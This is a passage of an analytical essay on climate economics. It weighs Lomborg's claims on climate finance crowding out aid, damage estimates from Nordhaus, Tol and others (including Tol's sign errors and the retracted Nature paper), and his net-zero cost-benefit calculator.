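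### Has climate finance displaced aid?

Climate finance is the money that rich countries provide or raise to help developing countries cut emissions and adapt to warming. In 2009 they promised to reach $100 billion a year by 2020. They first met that goal in 2022, and the total was $136.7 billion in 2024, according to OECD figures reported in Down To Earth's *Developed economies deliver $136.7 billion in climate finance in 2024*. The OECD is an organization of mostly rich countries that keeps the official aid statistics.

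This money was meant to be "new and additional", but governments never agreed on what it should be additional to. The Center for Global Development, a think tank that studies global poverty, thinks the evidence points to "widespread substitution", with the amount depending on the definition. Three estimates give an idea of the scale:

- The charity CARE International calculated that 52 per cent of the climate finance from 23 rich countries between 2011 and 2020 had previously gone to development budgets, as reported in the Center for Global Development's *Why Is Climate Finance Such a Mess?*
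- Researchers at the same think tank traced $6.5 billion of the increase in 2022, the year donors first met the goal, to existing aid budgets. Eco-Business' *Rich countries met US$100 billion climate-finance goal by ‘relabelling existing aid’* describes their work.
- Almost 40 per cent of the climate finance that governments gave directly in 2021 went to projects that would have happened anyway. This figure comes from the research group Development Initiatives, by way of Merrick (2024), *Study highlights rise in ‘climate finance’ for non-climate projects*.

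Ian Mitchell of the Center for Global Development told the reporters that donors can reach a climate target without new money by putting a climate label on projects they already fund or by taking money from health and education. Relabelling breaks a promise, but it doesn't cut health or education spending. The 40 per cent figure is mostly about relabelling, so it gives Lomborg little support. CARE's estimate is closer to the evidence he needs, but it can't show what donors would have done without a climate target. Some might have spent the money on health, and others might have given less.

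A good part of the money also hasn't been paid out yet. *The Climate Finance Files* (Rivera, McNair and Haro Ruiz, 2026), a report for the anti-poverty campaign ONE, matched promises to payments. It found that $60.4 billion was paid in 2024, compared with $101.6 billion of public climate finance in the official figures, which mostly record commitments.

Even a complete transfer would help the poorest countries less than the totals suggest. Low-income countries received $9.6 billion of climate finance in 2024, according to the OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026), little more than a quarter of the cost of Lomborg's list. Lower-middle-income countries, which his list also covers, received about $53 billion, more than enough to fund it. But the total includes private investment, and most of the public money is loans. *The distorting effects of bilateral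 climate finance*, a paper from the French development institute FERDI, describes aid for cutting emissions as mostly debt for infrastructure in the better-off developing countries. A lender expects a wind farm loan to be repaid from electricity sales, so it can't turn that loan into an equally large grant for bed nets.

Climate finance has probably taken some money from health and education, and the critics are right to complain about it. The amount is probably tens of billions of dollars a year at most, out of the trillions they count as climate spending.

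### Gates, Gill and the aid budget

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates gave the argument a much larger audience in October 2025, just before the COP30 climate summit in Brazil. In *Three tough truths about climate* (Gates 2025), he wrote that climate change will have serious consequences but "will not lead to humanity's demise", and that the "doomsday outlook" was diverting resources from better ways to improve life in a warming world.

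Gates made this point mainly about aid. Aid for the poorest had never exceeded 1 per cent of rich countries' budgets, and it was shrinking. Gavi, the fund that buys vaccines for poor countries, would have 25 per cent less money for the next five years than for the previous five. It had spent $22 billion since 2000 and prevented 19 million deaths, at a little over $1,000 per life saved. Gates compared the 8 million people who die each year of poverty-related health problems with the about 500,000 who die of excessive heat.

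Gates also argued that development protects people from the climate. Researchers at the University of Chicago's Climate Impact Lab had projected deaths from climate change with and without the economic growth expected in poor countries. They projected less than half as many deaths with the growth, so Gates inferred that faster growth would reduce deaths further.

Lomborg welcomed the memo in *COP30 must move beyond doomsday narrative*, but Gates differs from him in tone and partly in substance. Gates called every tenth of a degree of avoided warming "hugely beneficial", still wanted zero emissions and asked governments to protect funding for clean technology. When President Trump took the memo to mean that Gates no longer believed in climate change, Gates called this a "gigantic misreading".

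Katharine Hayhoe, an atmospheric scientist at Texas Tech University, objected that Gates treated climate change as one more bucket to fill. In a discussion published as Covering Climate Now's *The Bill Gates Memo* (2025), she called it the hole in every other bucket, because warming makes hunger, disease and poverty worse. Warming does worsen all three, but that doesn't settle where the next dollar should go. A bed net protects a child from malaria this year, whereas a tonne of avoided emissions makes a tiny difference to malaria over many decades. To answer Gates, Hayhoe would have to show that cutting emissions saves more lives per dollar than fighting hunger, disease and poverty directly.

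Hausfather's reply was better. He agreed that the cuts to aid were a catastrophe, that projects in the poorest countries should put adaptation ahead of emission cuts, and that lenders should reconsider their restrictions on financing natural gas in Africa. But he saw little reason to expect that aid would increase if rich countries spent less on cutting emissions. He also thought Gates worried too little about the chance that the climate is more sensitive than expected. The economist Jeffrey Sachs, a critic of the 2004 ranking, said more bluntly in PBS's *Bill Gates calls for climate fight to shift focus from curbing emissions*, "There is no reason to pit poverty reduction versus climate transformation."

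Gates stood by his position, telling an audience at Caltech, "It's a numeric game in a world with very finite resources," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bill Gates doesn’t regret his controversial climate memo* (2025). This is literally true for Gates, who runs a foundation and can choose between spending on malaria and spending on carbon. It is also roughly true for an aid ministry, but not for a car buyer in China or an electricity company in Texas.

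Development banks also choose between climate and other causes. They put more than $103 billion into climate in 2025, nearly half of their financing, and the World Bank put in 48 per cent of its lending. Lomborg and Indermit Gill, a former chief economist of the World Bank, criticized this spending in *The Rich World's Climate Distraction*, published in the Wall Street Journal in September 2026 (Gill and Lomborg 2026; summarized in Messéant 2026). They would rather the banks pursue growth, because a 10 per cent rise in income per person could take nearly 100 million people out of high exposure to climate risks.

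The choice they describe is real, but a bank could redirect less than the 48 per cent, because climate lending includes adaptation, such as flood defences, which a poor country may want in any case. According to Carbon Brief's *Climate finance* page, the World Bank had already abandoned its climate finance goal by July, two months before the article came out.

Gill and Lomborg's historical claim is weaker. They say that development slowed when the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which give climate a larger place, replaced the Millennium Goals in 2016. Development has slowed, and is now at its slowest pace in 75 years according to *Global Progress*, a World Bank report by Mahler and Wadhwa (2026). But an index in Lomborg's own 2023 paper is evidence against the timing. The index, compiled by Sachs and colleagues, measures progress towards the goals, and it rose faster between 2015 and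 2019 than in any other five-year period since 2000. Its growth slowed markedly in 2020, and Lomborg thought Covid was the likely reason. The index covers much more than poverty, so it doesn't refute Gill and Lomborg's point that the number of poor people stopped falling, but it makes it hard to blame the change of goals for a general slowdown.

### What happened when donors cut back

Since 2025, several large donors have weakened their climate commitments, and health aid has fallen as well. If climate spending had been holding back health spending, those weaker commitments should have freed money for health.

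Aid from the main donor countries fell by 23.1 per cent in 2025, to $174.3 billion, the largest yearly fall on record. The United States cut its aid by 56.9 per cent and accounted for three quarters of the drop, according to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026). The Trump administration was also cutting domestic green energy subsidies at the time, but the savings did not go to foreign aid.

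Climate finance has shrunk too. Germany gave €4.7 billion in 2025, short of its €6 billion target (Wettengel 2026, *Germany misses international climate finance target amid budget cuts*). Its total aid fell by 17.4 per cent. Public pledges of climate finance dropped by more than 70 per cent in 2026 (Gabbatiss 2026, *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31*). The United Kingdom is a partial exception. In *The Evolution of UK Climate Finance*, Mitchell (2026) expects its total to stay broadly stable, but with less of it in grants and more in forms that do little for the least developed countries.

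Health did not gain from any of this. The OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term* (2026) forecasts that health aid will fall by 29 to 46 per cent from 2024 to 2026. Aid for malaria control and tuberculosis, both on Lomborg's list, would fall by up to 59.6 and 57.2 per cent respectively. Aid for energy would fall by 22.6 per cent.

For most sectors, the OECD assumed that each donor would divide its smaller budget as it had in 2024. Health does badly largely because the United States used to pay for so much of it, so these figures don't show that donors are protecting energy at the expense of health. The lower figure of 29 per cent allows for a shift in American priorities, with health getting 30 per cent of what remains. Detailed figures for 2025 are due in December 2026.

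The cuts also can't show what would happen if a donor kept its total aid constant and moved money out of climate. Health would probably gain in that case. But the OECD attributes the cuts to tight budgets, defence spending and domestic priorities, and those pressures reduced climate finance and health aid together, more than they made the two compete for a fixed budget. Rivera and colleagues found that 64 per cent of the climate finance that governments gave directly in 2024 came from countries that have since cut their aid or plan to.

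### Is worry limited too?

Gates complained that less effective climate projects divert attention as well as money. Psychologists have a similar idea, the "finite pool of worry", which holds that people can only worry so much, so when they worry more about one threat, they worry less about others. Elke Weber, a psychologist then at Columbia University, applied it to climate change in a 2006 article. She cited research on Argentine farmers, who worried less about politics when they became more worried about the climate, although the political risks had not changed.

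The pandemic was a much larger test, because a frightening new threat arrived everywhere at once. Darrick Evensen, Lorraine Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020. They found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen, though it should have fallen sharply if worry were finite. Matthew Sisco, Weber and colleagues reported in 2023 that people who became more worried about Covid tended to become more worried about climate change too, the opposite of what Weber's hypothesis predicts.

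Attention did behave more like a fixed quantity. Sisco's team found that people's attention to climate change fell as their attention to Covid grew, and Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh found that Twitter users posted less about climate change when Covid cases rose. People can apparently keep caring about a problem while talking about it less.

All of these pandemic studies tested whether a health emergency draws attention away from climate change, whereas Gates and Lomborg fear the reverse. The studies give little reason to think that people who worry about the climate care less about malaria. Crowding out is more plausible in news coverage and summit agendas, where time is limited. Researchers have since run experiments on whether talk of AI catastrophe similarly distracts from other problems.

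## How much economic damage does warming do?

Lomborg can treat climate change as a modest problem because the damage function he uses gives modest losses. *Welfare in the 21st century* (Lomborg, 2020) projects that people in 2100 will be 4.5 times as well off as today without climate damage, and 4.34 times with it. Other economists think the loss could be several times larger. Much of the disagreement comes from how economists measure the loss.

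### Three ways to estimate damage

The oldest method is to estimate the loss in each part of the economy, such as farming, coasts, energy and health, and add up the results. Nordhaus published the first such total in 1991, as *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (Keen, Lenton and colleagues, 2021) recounts. The losses he could measure came to about 0.25 per cent of American income for 3°C of warming. He raised this to about 1 per cent to cover everything else, an adjustment he called "purely ad hoc". His hunch was that the loss was unlikely to exceed 2 per cent.

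Adding up damage sector by sector makes it easy to allow for adaptation. Lomborg points out that a 70 cm rise in sea level might cost more than $100 trillion a year if no country raised its dykes, but that countries will surely raise them as they grow richer. The method's weakness is that any harm nobody has studied counts as zero unless the economist adds a guess.

Economists can also compare warm places with cool ones. Katrin Rehdanz and David Maddison used data from 65 countries to work out how much extra income people would need to stay as happy in a changed climate. But hot and cold countries also differ in history, trade and government. Comparing Florida with Minnesota also reveals little about changes that would affect both, such as a fall in world food production.

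Newer studies follow the same country or region from year to year and measure how its output changes when the weather is hot. This controls for lasting differences between countries, but the effects of a hot year can differ from those of a hot climate. People who expect heat every summer may buy air conditioning or plant different crops, while losses that a country can absorb once may build up if they recur.

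The answer also depends heavily on whether heat reduces the level of output or its growth. Suppose a hotter climate makes an economy 1 per cent smaller and growth then continues as before. In 2100 the economy is still only 1 per cent smaller than it would have been without the warming. But if the heat takes 0.3 percentage points off growth every year, the economy is 20 per cent smaller after 75 years. A few decades of records aren't enough to distinguish these two cases reliably.

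### Nordhaus's curve

Nordhaus combines the published estimates into a single curve. The latest version is in Barrage and Nordhaus (2023), in *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, which he wrote with Lint Barrage, an economist at ETH Zurich. Damage grows with the square of warming since pre-industrial times:

percentage of world output lost = 0.3467 × T²

- At 2°C, the loss is 0.3467 × 4 = 1.4 per cent.
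- At 3°C, it is 0.3467 × 9 = 3.1 per cent.
- At 6°C, it is 0.3467 × 36 = 12.5 per cent.

Published studies account for 1.6 points of the loss at 3°C. Barrage and Nordhaus added 1 point for tipping points, where part of the climate system changes abruptly or irreversibly. They added another 0.5, about a sixth of the total, as an educated guess at effects the studies generally leave out, such as extreme weather, social unrest and the loss of species.

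The curve implies very mild damage even at high temperatures. At 6°C of warming the loss is 12.5 per cent, so people who would otherwise be 4.5 times as well off as today would still be 3.9 times as well off. Yet Keen and colleagues cite research suggesting that 5.5°C would bring New York 55 days a year of heat and humidity deadly even to healthy people. Barrage and Nordhaus put a "warning label" on their formula at high temperatures, because they fitted it to estimates for 1 to 4°C. The formula is useful evidence about 3°C of warming but provides almost no reliable evidence about 6°C.

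Keen's team would reject the whole approach as unscientific. Their best evidence concerns tipping points, which Nordhaus left out of earlier versions of the standard damage formula. He justified this with a 2008 survey by the climate scientist Timothy Lenton and colleagues, which he read as finding no critical tipping points within 300 years unless warming reached 3°C. But Lenton, who co-wrote the critique, had warned that Arctic sea ice and the Greenland ice sheet could tip at between 0.5°C and 2°C. Nordhaus misread an important source, but he has since added the extra 1 per cent, and even tripling it would raise the loss at 3°C to only about 5 per cent.

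### Tol's survey and the missing minus signs

The claim that warming is good for the world comes mainly from a survey that Tol published in the Journal of Economic Perspectives in 2009. He fitted a curve to 14 estimates of how warming would affect world income, and the curve showed a net gain up to about 2°C. Ridley relied on the survey for "Why climate change is good for the world", a front-page article in The Spectator in October 2013. He wrote that climate change had done more good than harm so far and would probably continue to do so until around 2080.

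Even if the curve had been right, it would have been a poor argument against cutting emissions, because the gain peaked at about 1.1°C and further warming reduced it. Emission cuts mainly prevent the warming beyond that peak. The Climate Change Committee, Britain's official climate adviser, replied to Ridley and Lomborg in *Is climate change a global benefit?*, pointing out that warming could exceed 3°C before 2100 if emissions kept growing, and that all the models showed overall damage at higher temperatures. Tol himself had written in the 2009 paper that emission cuts "should err on the ambitious side".

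The curve was also wrong. Ward checked the survey against the original studies and found that it reported some losses as gains. In *Correction and Update*, Tol (2014) admitted that two estimates had lost their minus signs and blamed "gremlins". He had listed one of them, a 2.5 per cent loss, as a 2.5 per cent gain.

Tol's own early estimate, a 2.3 per cent gain from the first degree of warming, had looked normal among the false gains. In *A whole fleet of gremlins*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2014) noted that it became an obvious outlier once Tol restored the minus signs, because all the other studies projected losses or effects close to zero. Gelman also objected to fitting one curve to all the estimates, because they came from different models, each with its own curve, and were not repeated measurements of the same thing.

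Tol's correction added newer studies, which brought the total to 21 estimates. He wrote that on the new curve the effects of warming are "always negative, at least in expectation". Ward found further mistakes in the correction and listed them in CCCEP's *Errors in estimates of the aggregate economic impacts of climate change* (2014). For instance, Tol had placed two estimates at 2.9°C and 5.4°C of warming that belonged at 2.3°C and 4.8°C.

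In early 2015 the journal's editors published their own note and replaced Tol's graph with one from the IPCC that had no fitted line. They wrote that several reviewers had worried that such lines were "not meaningful" (quoted by the blogger Rabett (2015) in *Journal of Economic Perspectives Editor Tries Once More*). According to HuffPost's *Significant Errors in Study Suggesting Global Warming is Good for the World*, the IPCC had meanwhile removed a similar claim about the benefits of moderate warming from its own report. In 2017 Nordhaus and Andrew Moffat rechecked Tol's 21 estimates and found that 10 were inaccurate or impossible to replicate.

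Most studies of this kind support the more modest finding of Tol's survey, that 2 to 3°C of warming would cost a few per cent of income or less. The survey's finding of a net benefit did not hold up, although Tol and Ridley both returned to it. In January 2018 Tol published an update in which the first stage of warming was again beneficial, and Ridley told the House of Lords that this was the consensus among climate economists. Ward, writing for the LSE, showed that the result still depended on Tol's old estimate of a 2.3 per cent gain. The only other study with a gain put it at 0.1 per cent at most and left out health, ecosystems and extreme weather.

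Lomborg has used Tol's 2024 survey of 69 estimates from 39 studies to put the cost of warming at about 1 per cent of output on average this century and 2 per cent by the century's end. According to Ward, the survey again gets a sign wrong, listing a 3.8 per cent gain from 1°C of warming where the original study found a 3.8 per cent loss. Ward has persistently opposed both men, but anyone can check this kind of error. Tol's totals deserve little weight until someone independent has checked the data.

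### Lomborg's optimum of 3.75°C

Lomborg bases his optimum on an older, 2016 version of Nordhaus's model. The model adds up damage and policy costs over five centuries, with a discount rate that starts at about 4.4 per cent and slowly declines. In Nordhaus's calculation, the lowest total came from a worldwide carbon tax that held warming in 2100 to 3.5°C. Lomborg doubled the cost of policy because governments are unlikely to coordinate a single tax for centuries, and this raised the optimum to 3.75°C.

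| Warming in 2100 | Total cost with efficient policy | Total cost with policy twice as expensive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4.1°C, no new policy | $140 trillion | $140 trillion |
| Optimum: 3.5°C if efficient, 3.75°C if not | $108 trillion | $122 trillion |
| 3°C | $117 trillion | $166 trillion |
| 2.15°C | $218 trillion | $390 trillion |

Lomborg uses these results mainly to argue against the 2°C target, which he says would leave the world more than $250 trillion worse off. But the results, like Nordhaus's own totals, also support a carbon tax. Even with policy costs doubled, the optimal tax costs $17 trillion and prevents $36 trillion of damage.

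*A closer examination of the fantastical numbers in Bjorn Lomborg's new book* (Ward, 2020) called the 3.75°C optimum "completely out-of-date" before it was published. Nordhaus's later work supports that charge. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024), the published version of the 2023 paper, puts the optimum at 2.6°C. It estimates damage at 3°C as 3.1 per cent of output, up from 2.1 per cent in Nordhaus's 2018 work. The new model also has a different carbon cycle and allows policy to reduce greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide.

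The estimated net benefit of the 2°C target changed even more. In the older model, limiting warming to about 2°C with efficient policy was $78 trillion worse than no new policy. In the new one, a 2°C limit is $107 trillion better than continuing current policies, close to the $120 trillion gain from the optimum. Lomborg's objection that real policies are inefficient still applies, and doubling their cost would presumably raise the optimum, but from 2.6°C rather than 3.5°C.

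Nordhaus's mild damage estimates also justify a much higher carbon price than the world has. Under the new model's optimal policy, the social cost of carbon in 2020 is $50 a tonne. Barrage and Nordhaus put the actual average price worldwide at about $6.

### The higher estimates

Peter Howard and Thomas Sterner also surveyed published damage estimates, but found much larger losses than Nordhaus did. Barrage and Nordhaus take 9 per cent of output at 3°C, about three times Nordhaus's own figure, as a reasonable middle value from Howard and Sterner's work, though they have reservations about how the pair chose and analysed their studies. When Barrage and Nordhaus put the higher damages into their model, the social cost of carbon rises from $50 to $124 a tonne and the 2°C target passes the cost-benefit test.

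In 2015 Marshall Burke, Solomon Hsiang and Edward Miguel used year-to-year changes in temperature and output to estimate that 4.3°C of warming between 2010 and 2100 would reduce world output by 23 per cent. That warming would bring the temperature to about 5°C above the pre-industrial level. At that level, Nordhaus's current formula gives a loss of about 9 per cent and the curve based on Howard and Sterner about 26 per cent, though both figures are for warming well outside the range where economists have much evidence.

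Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig reached a still higher figure in a 2024 working paper. They related output to global temperature instead of each country's own temperature, and estimated that 1°C of global warming lowers world output by about 12 per cent. Their method can pick up harm that studies of local temperature miss, such as damage from storms that draw energy from warmer oceans. But the world has only one global temperature record, so it is harder to rule out that something else, such as an oil shock, caused the fall in output.

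In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency put the social cost of carbon at $190 a tonne, up from the government's earlier figure of $51. Most of the difference between the agency's estimate and Nordhaus's comes from the discount rate, not from greater expected damage. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (Rennert et al., 2022) gives $185 a tonne, with a range from $44 to $413, using a rate of 2 per cent. Barrage and Nordhaus get $66 under current policies with their usual rate, which starts at 4.5 per cent. At a constant 2 per cent, their model gives $176.

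### The retracted Nature paper

In April 2024, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) published a much higher estimate in *Nature*. Using four decades of data from about 1,600 regions, they projected that climate change would cost $38 trillion a year by 2049 and that the loss would reach 62 per cent of world output by 2100. A network of central banks and financial supervisors based its updated climate scenarios on the paper, according to the EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken*.

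Critics later found that faulty data from one country, Uzbekistan, for 1995 to 1999 had distorted the results. Woodward and Ballard (2025) reported in *Climate Change Study Predicting Dire Economic Damage Is Retracted* that without Uzbekistan, the projected loss in 2100 fell from 62 to 23 per cent. Hsiang, one of the three economists who found the problem, had no obvious interest in making climate damage look small, since his own work with Burke and Miguel points to large losses.

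Christof Schötz, a researcher at the Technical University of Munich and PIK, raised a more basic objection. Regions in the same economic zone tend to grow and shrink together, so 1,600 regions provide far less independent evidence than 1,600 unrelated regions would. Schötz calculated that the results were not statistically significant once he allowed for this.

The authors retracted the paper on 3 December 2025, acknowledging that the changes were too substantial for a correction. Their revised analysis puts the loss of income after 26 years at 17 per cent instead of 19, with a wider range of uncertainty. Schötz told Retraction Watch (2025) that the revised analysis does not solve the problem he raised. In *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025), PIK takes full responsibility for the error and says the authors will submit a new version for peer review.

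Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist and frequent critic of climate research, complained that the retraction came more than 18 months after Nature first learned of the flaws (Pielke (2025), in *A Huge Retraction, the Usual Playbook, and Reason for Optimism*). That delay was too long, but Tol's errors went uncorrected for five years. In both cases a few bad numbers greatly changed the headline result, and influential readers used that result before anyone had checked the data. The 62 per cent figure is no longer credible, but the corrected figure is about the same as Burke's estimate, which is still several times higher than Lomborg's.

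These are the main estimates that remain in the debate:

| Source | Warming | Loss of world output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lomborg | 4°C | 3.6% |
| Barrage and Nordhaus | 3°C | 3.1% |
| Barrage and Nordhaus | 4.5°C | 7.0% |
| Howard and Sterner, middle value | 3°C | 9% |
| Burke, Hsiang and Miguel | 4.3°C after 2010 | 23% |
| Bilal and Känzig | 1°C | 12% |

A reasonable range for the loss from 3°C of warming is about 3 to 9 per cent of output, though some serious studies put it higher. Lomborg's estimate of 3.6 per cent at 4°C is too low even by Nordhaus's current formula, which gives 5.5 per cent. Lomborg took his figure from the 2017 survey by Nordhaus and Moffat, who fitted a loss of 2.9 per cent and raised it by a quarter to account for missing effects.

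Lomborg is nevertheless right that losses in this range would not end civilization. Under his forecast, a 9 per cent loss would still leave people 4.1 times as well off as today. But that figure is a world average, and the Climate Change Committee noted that the poor suffer most even in models with a net global gain. Average losses are also not enough to determine how much to spend on avoiding extreme outcomes.

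### Deaths from disasters and cold

Lomborg also argues that people are becoming much safer from climate disasters. By his count, floods, droughts, storms, fires and extreme temperatures killed almost half a million people a year in the 1920s and fewer than 20,000 a year in the 2010s. Because the population roughly quadrupled over the same period, each person's risk fell even further, by 99 per cent.

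Ward objects that the research centre compiling the data has warned against this comparison. Five famines caused by drought between the 1920s and the 1960s each killed more than a million people, which makes the early decades look exceptionally bad. Deaths had fallen by only 30 per cent compared with the 1910s.

Lomborg has a good reply. The records for the 1910s are especially incomplete, and omit, for example, a famine in Persia that probably killed about two million people. Because the population has grown, even a 30 per cent fall in deaths would mean each person's risk fell by more than 80 per cent. A study covering 1980 to 2016, which avoids the early famines, found that the death rate from weather disasters fell to less than a sixth of its earlier level.

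The decline in deaths is real, but it mainly shows that richer, better organized societies protect people from disasters. The risk of dying in an earthquake, tsunami or volcanic eruption fell by 85 per cent over the same century, for reasons unrelated to climate. The decline therefore doesn't show that the weather has become less dangerous, or how many people would have died without warming.

Cold kills more people than heat worldwide, so the critics argue that warming will save lives. It will save some, and the British government's risk assessment expected fewer winter deaths. But warming would prevent only some deaths from cold, because many happen in badly heated homes during winters that would still be cold.

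According to The Bulwark's *Calculating Climate Costs*, Lomborg cites a study that found that cheaper heating, thanks to fracking, prevents about 11,000 American deaths each winter. Because that benefit comes from lower energy prices, it is a good reason to protect poor households from high heating bills, but not evidence about whether a warmer climate would be safer. Warming also brings more deaths from heat, especially in hot countries where few people can afford air conditioning. *The mortality cost of carbon*, which adds deaths from heat and cold to Nordhaus's 2016 model, counts the overall change in mortality as a loss in addition to the economic damage.

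## Does reaching net zero cost more than it saves?

On 10 November 2026, as the COP31 climate summit began in Turkey, Lomborg launched NetZeroCostBenefit.com, a website where anyone can pick a country and see what reaching net zero by 2050 would cost and what the climate benefit would be worth. Net zero means removing as much greenhouse gas from the atmosphere as is still emitted. In *Why net zero is a bad deal for Indonesia*, Lomborg (2026) put the global cost at $255 trillion and the damage avoided at $24 trillion, or nine cents of benefit for each dollar spent.

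He promoted the result heavily. In *Lomborg och Fraser Institutes samordnade motstånd till klimatåtgärder inför klimatmöte COP31*, the Swedish writer Maths Nilsson (2026) counted 34 Facebook posts in a week that linked to the site or to Lomborg's newspaper articles. Several of the articles applied the calculation to a single country, such as Bangladesh, Egypt, Nigeria or South Africa.

### How the calculator reaches nine cents

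Lomborg explained the method most fully in a column for Ghanaian readers, Graphic Online's *Net Zero is a bad deal for Ghana*. The calculation has three inputs:

- MAGICC, a simplified climate model that the UN's climate reports use throughout, converts a country's emission cuts into a lower temperature in 2100.
- Economic models supply the cost. The IPCC collected nearly a thousand estimates, but Lomborg found only three models that reach net zero by 2050 from today's actual emissions. They put the loss in 2050 at between 3 and 19 per cent of world output. He uses the middle one, 7.2 per cent, measured against current policies.
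- Surveys by Tol and Nordhaus supply the damage, which is 1.8 to 2.8 per cent of world output by 2100 under current policies. Net zero would avoid only part of it.

The site then adds up costs and avoided damage from 2027 to 2100. Ghana's cost comes to 20.9 trillion cedis and its benefit is 920 billion, about 4 per cent of the cost. Ghana's cuts would lower the world's temperature in 2100 by 0.00554°C. That temperature figure means little, because any small country has a tiny effect on the global temperature and bears a tiny part of the global cost. The comparison in cedis is fairer, since Lomborg counts the benefit of Ghana's cuts to the whole world, not just to Ghanaians.

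None of the inputs is Lomborg's own, as he writes, but he chose among them, and the choice of cost model makes a large difference. If the total cost is proportional to the loss in 2050, the first two columns of results below follow from his own figures. The last column triples the damage given by Nordhaus's formula, which roughly matches the higher estimate based on Howard and Sterner's survey.

| Loss of output in 2050 | Total cost | Return per dollar | Return with triple damage |
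| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | $106 trillion | 23 cents | 68 cents |
| 7.2% | $255 trillion | 9 cents | 28 cents |
| 19% | $673 trillion | under 4 cents | 11 cents |

The costs of global net zero by 2050 exceed the benefits in every row, so Lomborg's conclusion doesn't depend on his choice of the middle model. But the figure of nine cents is far too precise for a result based on three models whose costs differ by a factor of six. At 68 cents, the benefits he leaves out could be enough to reverse the result.

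### Why the cost models disagree

A model of this kind starts with a forecast of the economy under current policies. The modeller then imposes a limit on emissions and computes the cheapest set of changes that would meet it, such as closing coal plants, building solar farms and heating homes with electricity. These changes make energy more expensive, which leaves less money for everything else. The cost of the policy is the difference between forecast output with and without the limit.

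The answer depends on what the modeller assumes about the future price of clean technology, how fast companies can build it and how much carbon dioxide they can remove from the air. It also depends on whether some cuts are free. Engineers who add up individual measures get considerably lower costs than economic models, and nearly all of the difference comes from measures that appear to cost nothing or save money, such as insulation that pays for itself. Economic models usually exclude these because modellers assume people would already have adopted them. The engineers probably miss some hidden costs, such as the nuisance of having builders in the house, but people almost certainly overlook some savings.

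The deadline matters too. Lomborg had good reason to reject models in which the cuts began years ago, because the world didn't make those cuts. But going from today's emissions to zero in about 24 years is an extremely steep path, and owners would have to scrap many power stations and boilers early. If each further tonne costs steadily more to avoid than the last, the first half of the cuts costs only a quarter of the total. A poor return on the whole programme is therefore little guide to whether a government should do half of it, or finish in 2070.

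On the other hand, these models generally assume efficient policies, and Lomborg is right that real ones cost more.

In 2022 the consultancy McKinsey estimated that reaching net zero would take $275 trillion of investment by 2050, or $9.2 trillion a year. Gernot Wagner, in *The Cost to Reach Net Zero By 2050 Is Actually a Bargain*, pointed out that this total includes money the world spends anyway. The world was already putting $3.7 trillion a year into high-emission assets such as oil wells and petrol cars, and $2 trillion into clean ones, which left $3.5 trillion a year of new spending. Investment would also have to grow under current policies, and net zero would take only $25 trillion more than those policies over thirty years.

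A newer estimate shows how much the baseline matters. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, puts the required investment at $197.5 trillion over 25 years. Mark Gongloff (2026) writes in *On climate action, a $200 trillion glass is half full* that this is $92.5 trillion more than the world would invest at today's rate. The difference is $3.7 trillion a year, about 3 per cent of today's world output.

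Lomborg avoids the mistake Wagner describes, because his 7.2 per cent is a loss measured against current policies. But McKinsey's $275 trillion doesn't corroborate his similar figure of $255 trillion, because McKinsey counts spending on assets such as power stations and cars, which later save investors money on fuel, while Lomborg counts lost output.

### Is the future discounted?

The Ghana column gives its totals in "today's money" and states no discount rate. The phrase could mean only that Lomborg adjusted for inflation, but his figures suggest that he also discounted. Ghana's cost in 2045 alone is 852 billion cedis. If the annual cost stayed at that level, the following 55 years would add up to about 47 trillion cedis, more than twice his total for the whole period. So either the annual cost falls sharply after 2045 or he discounted it.

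The world total supports the same conclusion. If world output is now about $115 trillion and grows by 2 per cent a year, and the cost of net zero rises evenly to 7.2 per cent of output in 2050 and stays at that share, the total cost to 2100 would be about $1,300 trillion without discounting. A discount rate of a little under 4 per cent reduces it to $255 trillion.

Critics often say that the discount rate decides Lomborg's results. Martin Jendrischik (2026), in *Björn Lomborg*, makes this one of his main objections, and cites a comparison by Oxford researchers in which a difference of 3.6 percentage points was worth $7 trillion. The objection is weaker for the calculator. On the assumptions above, cutting the rate to 2 per cent would raise the return from nine cents to only about 11 or 12, because both costs and benefits late in the century would count for more.

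Stopping in 2100 is a more serious flaw. Much of the carbon dioxide emitted this century will still be in the air in the next, so cuts made by 2050 will keep preventing damage long after the calculator's end date. The calculator also leaves out costs after 2100, but these should be shrinking by then if clean technology keeps getting cheaper. The discount rate has much more influence in models that run for centuries. Energi og Klima's *Have we discounted our future* describes how policies that maximize welfare may let the world warm by 3.5°C by 2100, while with a low discount rate the best path resembles a low-cost route to 2.5°C.

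The calculator also counts only climate benefits. Burning less coal and diesel reduces soot, and people living near power stations and roads benefit straight away, so discounting hardly reduces the value of the cleaner air. The calculator's damage estimates are averages that give little weight to tail risk.

### The Paris pledges and the 17 cents

Before the 2015 Paris summit, Lomborg calculated in the journal *Global Policy* that governments' pledges would reduce warming in 2100 by at most 0.17°C. The Grantham Research Institute's *New paper by Bjorn Lomborg suffers from fundamental methodological flaw* (2015) summarizes a reply by Ward, written for the same journal.

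The temperature in 2100 depends on all emissions up to then, but the pledges only went as far as 2030, so the result came almost entirely from what Lomborg assumed about the following seventy years. He assumed that the United States, the European Union and China would make no further cuts after 2030, and in most cases that their emissions would rise. In some of his scenarios the rise cancelled the earlier cuts completely.

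Ward also objected to the baseline. Lomborg had measured the pledges against RCP8.5, the most extreme of the IPCC's scenarios, in which emissions grow strongly throughout the century and the world warms by 4.3°C. Lomborg's version of the pledges led to more warming than some other scenarios without new climate policy, which makes no sense as an estimate of the pledges' effect.

Ward was right on the main point. Lomborg presented his result as the effect of the pledges, but it came mostly from assuming that governments would give up afterwards. It is fair to examine that scenario, especially when no one can enforce the pledges. Lomborg's 2026 calculator is better because it assumes that a country reaches net zero and stays there, and because it measures the effect against current policies, under which the UN Environment Programme now expects about 2.8°C of warming.

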